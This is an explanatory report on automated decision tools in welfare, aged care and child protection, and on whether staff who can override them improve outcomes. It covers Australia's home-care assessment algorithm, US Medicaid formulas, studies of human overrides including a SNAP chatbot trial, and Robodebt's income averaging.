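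An algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same answers, but two assessors may still record the same person differently. Pugh acknowledged that the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it". An assessor on the phone cannot see how someone gets out of a chair and may record less difficulty than an assessor in the room would. Two people with the same needs can also have different funding if one was assessed under the old system, because the department did not reassess people who moved to the new programme from Home Care Packages.

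Critics' main objection is that accurate answers can still produce a wrong result. Since November 2025, providers and clients have warned that the tool assigns lower levels of care to people who apply for more help as their health declines, and denies care to some people who clearly need it. The department replied that the algorithm relied on what assessors entered. Independent MP Monique Ryan objected that an assessor could enter everything correctly and still get a result that was "entirely wrong", as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports.

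Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers see clients' needs at first hand, but they also earn more when clients have larger budgets. Examples collected by an interested party cannot establish an error rate, even if every one is valid.

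Another criticism is that the tool's 11 instruments have each been validated separately, but their errors compound when assessors use them together, according to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*. If each instrument were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only about 57% of cases. The effect on funding is probably smaller, since few people need every instrument and a small error may leave their funding level unchanged. Even so, validating each instrument does not validate the combined result, which has to be tested separately.

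### What the trial could show

The 22,000 assessments came from a three-month trial that started in April 2023. The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department and identified several limitations that matter for the later ban on overrides. Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, completed each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for using them. Assessors also made little use of the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

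Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. The firm said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding. The review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The firm also had not examined the modelling, and it urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion.

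Assessors in the trials could override the result. Atkinson told the Senate that assessors could also do so in an earlier, smaller trial in 2022, overseen by Flinders University, in which they used a prototype on actors playing older people. Trials with an override can show where assessors disagree with an algorithm, if someone records and studies the disagreements, but not what happens to people when an assessor disagrees and has to accept the result.

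The department has since cited more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it used to change the classification algorithm. It is disputed whether the changed version was tested in the field before launch. *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement by the Nationals, an opposition party, claims that officials confirmed to a Senate committee that the current algorithm had no live trial. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

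### What the review figures count

A person who disagrees with their level can ask the department for an internal review within 28 days of receiving the decision. Requests have risen nearly sixfold, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. By April 2026 the department had registered around 800 requests under the new Act. Reviewers had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them (13%). More than 600 people were still waiting for an answer.

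By early June, the number of finalised requests had reached 606.

| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests | Share of finalised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 132 | 22% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed 132 decisions, which is 22% of all 606 finalised requests and 59% of the 224 requests that ended with the decision either changed or affirmed. The 59% figure is the better guide to what happens when a reviewer rules on a case, but the 65 unexplained requests make it uncertain. The rate would be 46% if reviewers affirmed all 65 of those decisions and 68% if they changed them all.

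Withdrawals need an explanation as well, because they outnumber the changed decisions. Some people may have given up or died, and others may have got what they needed through a new assessment. Some of the requests without legal standing may have come from relatives who did not know that only the older person or a registered supporter can ask for a review. Without the reasons, nobody can tell how many of these 317 people had a wrong decision that was never reviewed.

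Neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, and many people with wrong results never ask. The April count also covered decisions by assessment organisations generally, which can include matters other than the funding level.

A changed decision does not show that the algorithm miscalculated, either. Section 81-10 defines the criteria for each level, so a reviewer bound by the same criteria would have to find a wrong or missing answer before awarding a different level. On that reading, someone whose answers were all accurate could lose the review even if every clinician involved thought the funding was too low. The department's prepared answers gave assessors no other route for such a person. In response to the question of what happens if the client, assessor or delegate disagrees with the result,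 the department explained how the algorithm works and noted that the client could request a reconsideration.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

At first, the software locked an assessment once the assessor finalised it, which made even simple mistakes awkward to fix. If someone found an error after the decision, the delegate had 42 days from the decision to request a correction.

The department planned to let delegates return a finished assessment to the assessor before making the decision, starting on 29 June 2026. The assessor could then correct or add information and run the algorithm again, and the delegate would see both the original and new results. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reported these details from training materials for assessment agencies. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool,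 called the change "a potential workaround" that would spare the department from admitting a problem.

Returning the file lets an assessor correct an input error, such as an omitted fall or a wrong mobility score, and the new result should be right if the algorithm is sound. If the answers were already accurate, the assessor has nothing legitimate to change. An assessor who believes the person needs level 5 might then be tempted to exaggerate an answer until the algorithm assigns level 5. That would be a workaround like the false birth dates that Kansas warned its staff about. It would also corrupt the data that the department uses to monitor the algorithm, because the algorithm would seem to be giving people the right level.

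By early June, Health Minister Mark Butler had announced a three-month review of the tool, but it did not cover human oversight, as Egan (2026) reported in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, proposed a bill to restore assessors' decision-making authority, which the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock co-sponsored. The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn the result on the ground that the tool had understated someone's care needs or priority.

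That wording covers both algorithms, but only errors that hurt the applicant. An assessor who thought the tool had awarded too much would have no new power to lower the amount. This protects older people from losing funding through an override, but it does not address the department's worry about over-allocation. Regional differences could also return if some assessors used the power more freely than others.

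The Senate had passed the bill by early July, over the governing Labor Party's opposition. It also had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Rae then promised that the government would develop its own form of human oversight over the winter, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). In late October the law still gave assessors no power to replace the algorithm's result.

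The government's alternative is a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it announced on 16 October and expects to open in January 2027. Assessors will be able to ask the department to review a result they consider wrong. This should help some people without making them start a review themselves. But the decision will still not rest with the assessor who has met the person, and the person may have to wait for the department to make it. The route will also need a legal basis for changing the result, because the department reads section 81-10 as not allowing a different result.

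### The Ombudsman and the Senate committee

The Ombudsman announced an investigation of the tool in April 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among several features of the programme that too often speed up older people's decline. The others included long waits, co-payments and higher prices, so the submission does not show how much harm the algorithm itself causes.

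In a report published on 26 October, Ombudsman Iain Anderson found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers produced a result, and he said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. Anderson welcomed the information the department had published about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. He also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, Australia's automated debt scheme.

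The ombudsman also found that the department had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality-control requirements in their contracts, and had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian article. These findings raise doubts about the department's defence of the algorithm, which depends on skilled assessors entering good information, and about the case for an override, which would depend on the same assessors having sound clinical judgement.

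According to Orange City Life, Anderson also said that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal framework, and might still not understand them. In its internal papers, the department had assured assessment organisations that the limits on overrides rested on "clear legal guidance".

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. According to Orange City Life, Anderson believes many outcomes were inappropriate, but his report gives no rate. Its evidence, which concerns design, oversight and legal authority, is enough to show that people lack a reliable way to correct a wrong result.

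One of Anderson's ten recommendations was legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. This is broader than the Senate bill, which covers only results that understate need or priority. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. Anderson doubted that referring decisions to the department would be sufficient. The government has separately announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priority, due to report in the first half of 2027.

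A month later, a Senate committee reached a similar conclusion. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change to the law so that clinicians could override the algorithms. Cedar News reported this on 26 November in *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The committee wanted a person to make the decision during the assessment, which the government's referral route would not provide. It was also concerned that the two algorithms often underestimated need.

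In response to the report, the committee's chair, Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne, accused the government of rationing care. Ruston said the findings supported the Coalition's view that an algorithm should never have the final say. Labor senators reserved their comments for the final report. The committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027, so the new review route will probably have operated for months before the inquiry ends.

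### Earlier formulas in Arkansas and Idaho

Two American states had already tried to use formulas to make care decisions more uniform, and the resulting disputes went to court. Arkansas had relied on nurses' judgement to recommend how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person on Medicaid should receive. From 2016 the state used an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their assessment answers, with a set number of hours for each group. Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours of care a week although their condition had not improved, and the nurse who assessed them could no longer restore those hours.

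Several recipients sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services in *Ledgerwood*, and the litigation revealed that the software did not account properly for diabetes and that the state had miscoded cerebral palsy. A nurse could not correct these errors by recording the diagnosis accurately, because correcting them required access to the code. In 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the method until it had properly adopted the rule, because the state had not given the public adequate notice. The order stopped the cuts under that rule but did not require the state to make the algorithm accurate.

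*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned the budget tool Idaho used to set how much Medicaid would spend on services for each adult with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, the notices did not explain why, so people could not tell whether to dispute an answer in their assessment or the calculation. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from reducing budgets until it gave proper notice.

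The case also revealed that the state had derived the tool's formula from only about a third of the available records. The developers had discarded the rest because the data were incomplete or made no sense. A caseworker could not fix the formula by correcting one person's file. In 2016 a federal district court ruled that the tool produced arbitrary results and violated the participants' right to due process, and ordered the state to fix it. Under a settlement the following year, Idaho agreed to develop a new way of setting budgets.

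## Whether staff who may override do so, and whether it helps

If Australia restores assessors' power to override the home-care algorithm, older people will benefit only if assessors use that power in the right cases. Staff in other public services can already override algorithms, but some hardly ever do, and those who do can introduce errors as well as correct them.

### Why staff let a wrong result stand

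One cause is automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. A caseworker makes an omission error when the system raises no warning and they therefore miss a child left off the household record. They make a commission error when they accept a refusal for excess income even though a payslip in the file shows that the income figure is wrong.

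Research has found that complex tasks and time pressure can make automation bias worse, and that people's experience and confidence in their own decisions also affect it. Much of that research concerned pilots, clinicians and operators of control systems, who had to diagnose something that a person could in principle check, as a caseworker can check a claimant's income. When people forecast something uncertain, such as a student's results, researchers have more often found algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. A caseworker might therefore trust a rules engine too much and a statistical risk score too little.

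Output targets add to the time pressure. Suppose a caseworker has to finish 20 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every 22.5 minutes. Checking a doubtful wage with an employer might take 45 minutes, the time allowed for two cases. If managers count only finished cases, a caseworker who makes that check looks slow, and the error they prevent doesn't appear in the figures.

Agencies also tend to ask for an explanation only when someone disagrees with the software, as in Australian home care. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring case uninvestigated, but not to investigate it. Such rules make agreeing less work than disagreeing, even for staff with no particular faith in the software.

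Fear of blame also discourages overrides. A caseworker who accepts a wrong result can point to the software, but one who overrides a result will have to defend the decision personally if an auditor disagrees. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability made people less prone to automation bias. The problem arises when staff have to answer for their overrides but never for the results they accept.

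### Three profiles in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of assistance they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a publication on human rights and the internet, the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the final score to choose the profile. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas links the scheme to job centres' efforts to become more efficient after the global financial crisis.

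Front-line staff collected some of the information in a computer-based interview. The questions sounded open-ended, but the one about a person's main obstacle to returning to work had 22 fixed answers. According to the version of the article published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, about 2% of unemployed people fell into profile I, 65% into profile II and 33% into profile III. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that people in profile III had less chance of getting help, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely than others to be placed there.

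Clerks could change the profile the software assigned. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

It is difficult to treat the rarity of overrides as a sign that clerks approved of profiling. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks may still have thought nearly every profile was right, because these answers came from job centres and concerned the system as a whole. A clerk could dislike profiling and still see no reason to move a particular person from profile III to profile II.

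### Counting the fixed and the spoiled

To find out whether overrides help, someone has to count the results that staff fix and the results that they spoil. Let *e* be the share of the software's results that are wrong, *s* the share of those wrong results that staff fix, and *f* the share of right results that staff spoil. Staff then fix *e·s* of all results and spoil (1 − *e*)·*f* of them, so the net gain is:

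*e·s* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

If the software gets 10 of every 100 cases wrong, and staff correct half of those errors but wrongly change 5% of the right results, they fix 5 cases and introduce 4.5 new errors. That leaves 9.5 wrong results per 100 cases instead of 10.

The gain disappears when the two terms are equal, at *f* = *e·s* / (1 − *e*). With the same error rate and the same share of errors fixed, that is 0.05 / 0.90, or about 5.6%. Staff who fix half of all errors would therefore do more harm than good if they spoiled 6% of the right results, because there are nine right results for every wrong one.

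The value of an override also depends on how accurate the software is. If it were wrong only 2% of the time, the same staff would fix 1 result and spoil 4.9 in every hundred, a net loss of 3.9. If it were wrong 30% of the time, they would fix 15 and spoil 3.5, a net gain of 11.5. If an agency improves its software without reconsidering when staff should override it, overrides could therefore start to cause more errors than they correct.

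The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but wrongly cutting a disabled person's home care does more harm than a $10 overpayment. A power to override could therefore be worth having even if staff introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. The formula also leaves out the cost of staff time.

An override rate alone cannot supply these numbers. In the hypothetical offices below, staff override one result in every hundred.

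| Office | Wrong results from the software, per 100 | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong results after the human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, alert staff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, staff who accept nearly everything | 20 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Mediocre software, one mistaken override | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

A low override rate may mean that the software is accurate or that staff are rubber-stamping its results, and a high rate may mean that staff are correcting a bad tool or ignoring a good one. It is more useful to know how often staff are right when they disagree with the software. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) compares workers' accuracy when they follow an AI's recommendations and when they do not.

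Override rates also leave out input corrections, such as fixing a mistyped wage. Polish clerks entered people's interview answers, so they may have used some of their judgement in choosing among those 22 answers, which would not show up as a changed profile. To estimate *s* and *f*, an agency would have to re-examine a sample of accepted results as well as overridden ones, or plant known errors among the cases and count how many of them staff catch.

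### Machine advice compared with human advice

Staff might also follow bad advice from any source, in which case automation bias would not explain their behaviour well. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in experiments where participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. The prediction was attributed to an algorithm for some participants and to a human expert for others. Participants found the algorithm's prediction no more persuasive than the expert's, so the experiments gave no evidence of automation bias in this sense.

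A second experiment produced the same result. It also showed that participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. When the two researchers repeated the test with civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but they did not find the ethnic difference.

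These experiments suggest that replacing software with a human adviser would not necessarily make the official who receives the advice more critical of it. They do not show that people are good at rejecting wrong advice, because participants could have followed wrong advice from the algorithm and the expert equally often.

If officials correct harsh errors less often for one ethnic group, the average net gain can be positive while that group benefits little or not at all. An agency would therefore need to calculate *s* and *f* separately for each group. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

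### Call workers who saw the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County let De-Arteaga and colleagues study real overrides of wrong scores, though in child protection rather than benefits. Staff on the county's hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a statistical model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with public services. If the score for a child's risk of entering foster care was 18 or higher, the system marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and only a supervisor could approve not investigating.

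For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but others were far off. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, including a period before the tool was in use.

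The tool changed which families the county investigated. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, so staff were clearly paying attention to the scores. They and their supervisors still rejected about a third of the flags, investigating only 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, even though rejecting a flag required extra approval.

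Staff were modestly more likely to reject a flag when it resulted from a miscalculated score. They investigated 57% of those cases, compared with 66% of flagged cases overall. They still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families, and they declined to investigate many families whose scores had been calculated correctly.

The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The two rates would have been the same if staff had followed only the displayed score. Among the cases they visited in this range, investigators later opened a case for services in more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the call workers' judgement, although nobody knows what investigators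 would have found in the families they did not visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a clear difference for overestimated scores only at the top of the range, so staff may have been better at noticing danger the score missed than at dismissing a false alarm. That would matter in a benefit office, because a false alarm about excess income or an overpayment can cost a claimant money.

Putting the 57% and 66% straight into the formula would be a mistake, because a correctly calculated score does not guarantee a correct decision. The score estimated risk from a family's history, but staff also had to consider what the caller had just reported, so they could be right to reject an accurate flag. In an income test, however, a correct calculation under a lawful rule usually determines the correct decision.

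De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff did well partly because they could still open the underlying records. When the model wrongly received a zero for a family's past contact with the agency, the true history remained in the database. Staff had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed. The study cannot show whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would catch as many errors. The researchers also studied past events that they did not control, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

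### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a more controlled study of a similar tool, again in child protection. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, grouped by household, to one of two groups. Teams of about five social workers could see a risk score when they discussed families in one group but not the other. Consulting the score was voluntary, and the teams kept full authority over which families to investigate. Their notes recorded a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

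Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, though this result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall, so the improvement appears to come from better choices about which families to visit.

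Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase, so the teams were not simply obeying the score. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score helped teams spend less effort looking up a family's history and more on what had changed, such as who now lived in the home. The social workers had also heard the current allegation read aloud, which the algorithm never received. A child with no history could therefore have a low score and an allegation that legally required an investigation.

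The trial is good evidence that the tool helped the staff, but it did not directly test whether the staff's overrides improved on the tool. That would have required letting the algorithm alone make decisions for some families, which Grimon and Mills say was legally and practically impossible. Instead, they used the trial data to estimate the comparison. Their estimates indicate that staff with the algorithm would probably have done better than the algorithm alone, and that forcing staff to investigate every child above a certain score would not have helped. This suggests that overrides helped on balance, but the result depends on the models used to fill in decisions that nobody made.

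How much of this applies to benefits depends on what the caseworker knows that isn't in the software's data. An Australian assessor who has spent three hours with an older person may know a great deal that was never entered into the algorithm. A caseworker who sees only the same income figures as the rules engine can add little to its calculation, though they may recognise that a figure is implausible.

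### Benefit caseworkers with chatbot advice

The same problem now arises with language models in benefit work. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some US states are introducing chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Supporters of these tools often assume that a trained caseworker will catch the chatbot's mistakes.

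In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but do not decide claims. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. A control group of 31 received no advice. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question, and the researchers had chosen in advance which suggestions would be wrong. The chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on the participant.

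The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly on average. Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53–73% of the time, averaged 57%, and those with nearly perfect chatbots averaged 76%. Good advice helped a lot, but caseworkers scored well below what they would have if they had always followed it.

The effect of wrong advice is clearest in a subset of 35 questions on which at least some participants had seen a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these right without advice, 73% with correct advice and 18.5% with wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, because caseworkers who would have known the answer on their own gave it up when the chatbot suggested a different one.

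These results give rough values for the formula. Caseworkers fixed 18.5% of the wrong suggestions (*s*) and spoiled about 27% of the right ones (*f*). At those rates, they would improve on the chatbot only if it were wrong more than about 59% of the time. The real chatbot the trial was modelled on answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. With that accuracy, caseworkers would fix about 3 answers in 100 and spoil about 23, leaving about 65 right.

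That figure is probably too pessimistic, because the 35 questions were harder than the rest. Across the whole test, caseworkers whose chatbots were 80–93% accurate answered an average of 73% of questions correctly. This is still below the chatbots' own accuracy, so on this task the caseworkers' disagreements with the chatbots introduced more errors than they corrected.

The setting gave caseworkers little chance to do better. Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to look anything up, whereas a caseworker who doubted an answer could normally check the policy manual. The clients in the questions were imaginary, so caseworkers could not use what they knew about a real household. They did not, however, have to write prompts. About half the questions did not resemble the situations they usually dealt with. Government eligibility workers have more training in SNAP and cover fewer programmes, so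 they might catch more errors, although the questions were based on the kinds of mistake they make.

Caseworkers in the trial also judged the advice poorly. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They said they followed its suggestions about 70% of the time, and the rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. They spent a median of 37 seconds on each question, compared with 38 seconds in the control group, so there is no sign that they took extra time to check the advice.

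This makes staff's own accounts of their independence hard to rely on. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials who used algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. The officials may have described their work honestly. But the Los Angeles caseworkers also combined the advice with their own judgement, accepting some suggestions and rejecting others, and they could not reliably tell which suggestions were wrong.

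*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a separate 14-week pilot of the real chatbot on the job, involving 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. The chatbot linked its answers to official sources, which should make checking easier, but the published summary doesn't report how often caseworkers followed a link or caught a mistake. Chen works for Nava, the company that built the chatbot.

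### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise faulty tools. In his view, people often cannot do the checking these policies require. The promise of a human check reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it should have repaired or rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the front-line worker who failed to catch it.

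The worked example shows how this could happen even with fairly capable staff. They catch half of the software's errors, and the agency can truthfully say that a person checks every decision, but the share of wrong decisions falls only from 10% to 9.5%. A claimant who hears about the human check would probably expect much more protection.

The chatbot trial supports Green's doubts that people can spot errors, at least when they can check the advice only against their own knowledge. The child protection studies are evidence against a general claim that oversight fails. Staff in Allegheny County noticed many cases where the score was too low, and Grimon and Mills estimate that the Colorado teams did better than their algorithm would have alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that full automation is risky and that staff should remain free to contradict a tool.

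But staff can catch errors in individual cases while the tool stays faulty, and the Allegheny study gives Green some support here. Call workers protected some families by overriding wrong scores, but they apparently did not realise that the system was miscalculating them, and the county did not learn from the overrides what to repair. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score, but that they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

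Green's argument does not justify removing the power to override while keeping the algorithm, as Australia did, because every error then stands unless the person affected asks for a review. The argument does give an agency reason to measure the tool's errors and its staff's corrections before presenting the human check as a safeguard. The trials with the most convincing results come from child protection, where staff had information that the algorithm lacked. A benefits agency would need to show that its own caseworkers also have such information and enough time to use it.

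## How automated debt notices shift the burden of proof to the recipient

The call workers in Allegheny County caught some wrong scores because they could read the family's records before acting. But an agency can also design a process that doesn't require an official to read anything. Software finds a difference between two sets of records and sends the recipient a letter. If the recipient cannot explain the difference, the agency demands repayment or stops paying benefits.

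An agency that wants a benefit repaid normally has to prove that it overpaid. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, "effectively shifted the onus" from Centrelink, the government's welfare agency, to the people it was pursuing, the administrative lawyer Joel Townsend told the Law Society Journal.

### From a discrepancy to a debt

For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Centrelink, compared the earnings that recipients declared with those that employers reported to the tax office. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. DHS decided whether to raise a debt only after these checks. This account comes from the royal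 commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

Under Robodebt, DHS planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff work as possible. A discrepancy now led to a letter instead of a check by an officer.

DHS sent the letter to the recipient's last known postal address or to their account on myGov, the government's online portal. The letter used wording such as "You need to tell us", although DHS had not issued it under any legal power to compel an answer. DHS left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would reply online. The letters could concern earnings from five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former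 boss that they had been on benefits.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes this step as inviting recipients to rebut the inference that they had under-reported their income. DHS acted on the inference unless the recipient rebutted it. People had many innocent reasons for not replying. Former recipients had moved house or stopped checking myGov, and others did not understand what DHS wanted. Only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, so DHS had good reason to expect that most people would not reply.

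Recipients who responded could end up in the same position as those who did not. If they logged on and confirmed that the employer and the total for the year were correct, DHS still spread that total evenly over the employment period, without warning them that it would.

If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, DHS raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty. The penalty required evidence that the recipient had failed to report a change in income, but the department's lawyers seem to have assumed that the average proved this too. DHS recovered the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds or sending in debt collectors. Its notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients who wanted to dispute a debt first had to work out how DHS had arrived at it.

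By 27 January 2017, DHS had averaged people's earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had covered, according to the overview in Tasmanian Times. The figure does not measure how many of these debts were wrong, because averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes.

### A false debt of $5,850

Suppose the person in the earlier averaging example, who earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then nothing, lost her job and properly claimed a benefit for the rest of the year. Assume that a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight before the benefit falls, and that each dollar above this reduces it by 50 cents. These are not Centrelink's actual rates.

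As before, averaging turns her $26,000 for the year into $1,000 in every fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | $0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit claimed | $450 |

The reduction is half of the $900 by which her supposed earnings exceed the $100 limit. Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, it produces a false debt:

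(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = 5,850

A 10% penalty would bring the demand to $6,435. Averaging also removes $1,000 of income from each fortnight she worked, but this does not reduce the debt because she was not claiming a benefit then.

The result depended heavily on the dates the employer gave. If the employer had reported that she worked only in the first 13 fortnights, DHS would have divided $26,000 by 13 and assigned $2,000 to each. None of that income would have fallen while she was on benefit, and there would have been no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

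Averaging can also greatly inflate a real debt. Suppose the woman earned $1,000 in each of two fortnights while on benefit and forgot to declare it. She owes $450 for each fortnight, or $900 in total. Her annual earnings are now $28,000, which averaging turns into about $1,077 a fortnight, and the demand comes to $6,350. She cannot truthfully say she owes nothing, and if she admits the mistake, she might assume the whole demand is right.

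The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people would get help in fortnights when they had little or no income. Averaging therefore applied the wrong legal test as well as producing an unreliable estimate.

Software faults caused further errors. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when an employer's name differed between the two sets of records. Recipients were supposed to correct all these errors on screens that DHS had not tested with users.

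### What compliance officers could check

Annette Musolino, the department's former chief counsel, told the royal commission that officers could replace the average with better data when it was available, The New Daily reports in *‘Massive failures’ on robodebt rollout*. In the example, using the woman's 13 payslips would have corrected the input and reduced the debt to zero.

DHS now left it to recipients to obtain the payslips. Kathryn Campbell, then the department's secretary, told the commission that legal advice permitted averaging as a "last resort". Commissioner Catherine Holmes objected that DHS was not using it that way, because it could have contacted employers first. When counsel asked Campbell whether it troubled her that averaging would create debts that did not exist, she answered that she was troubled that citizens "weren't able to engage with the system", according to InQueensland's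 *Robodebt bureaucrats not troubled by accuracy doubts raised over welfare debts* (2022).

Holmes's objection is convincing, because compliance officers routinely contacted employers before Robodebt. But they could do so for about 20,000 files a year, and DHS was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. Contacting employers in all those cases would have taken far more staff, and the predicted savings depended on using fewer.

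Musolino's evidence also seems to conflict with a Senate committee report reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2022). The committee cited a disability pensioner with a brain injury as an example of how staff "were unable to override automated processes". The accounts may both be right, because officers could replace the average if they had payslips but may have had no way to stop a debt that they only had good reason to doubt.

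DHS also told officers to send recipients back to the website, which the officers themselves struggled to use. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer people's enquiries, but this help came only after the letters had gone out.

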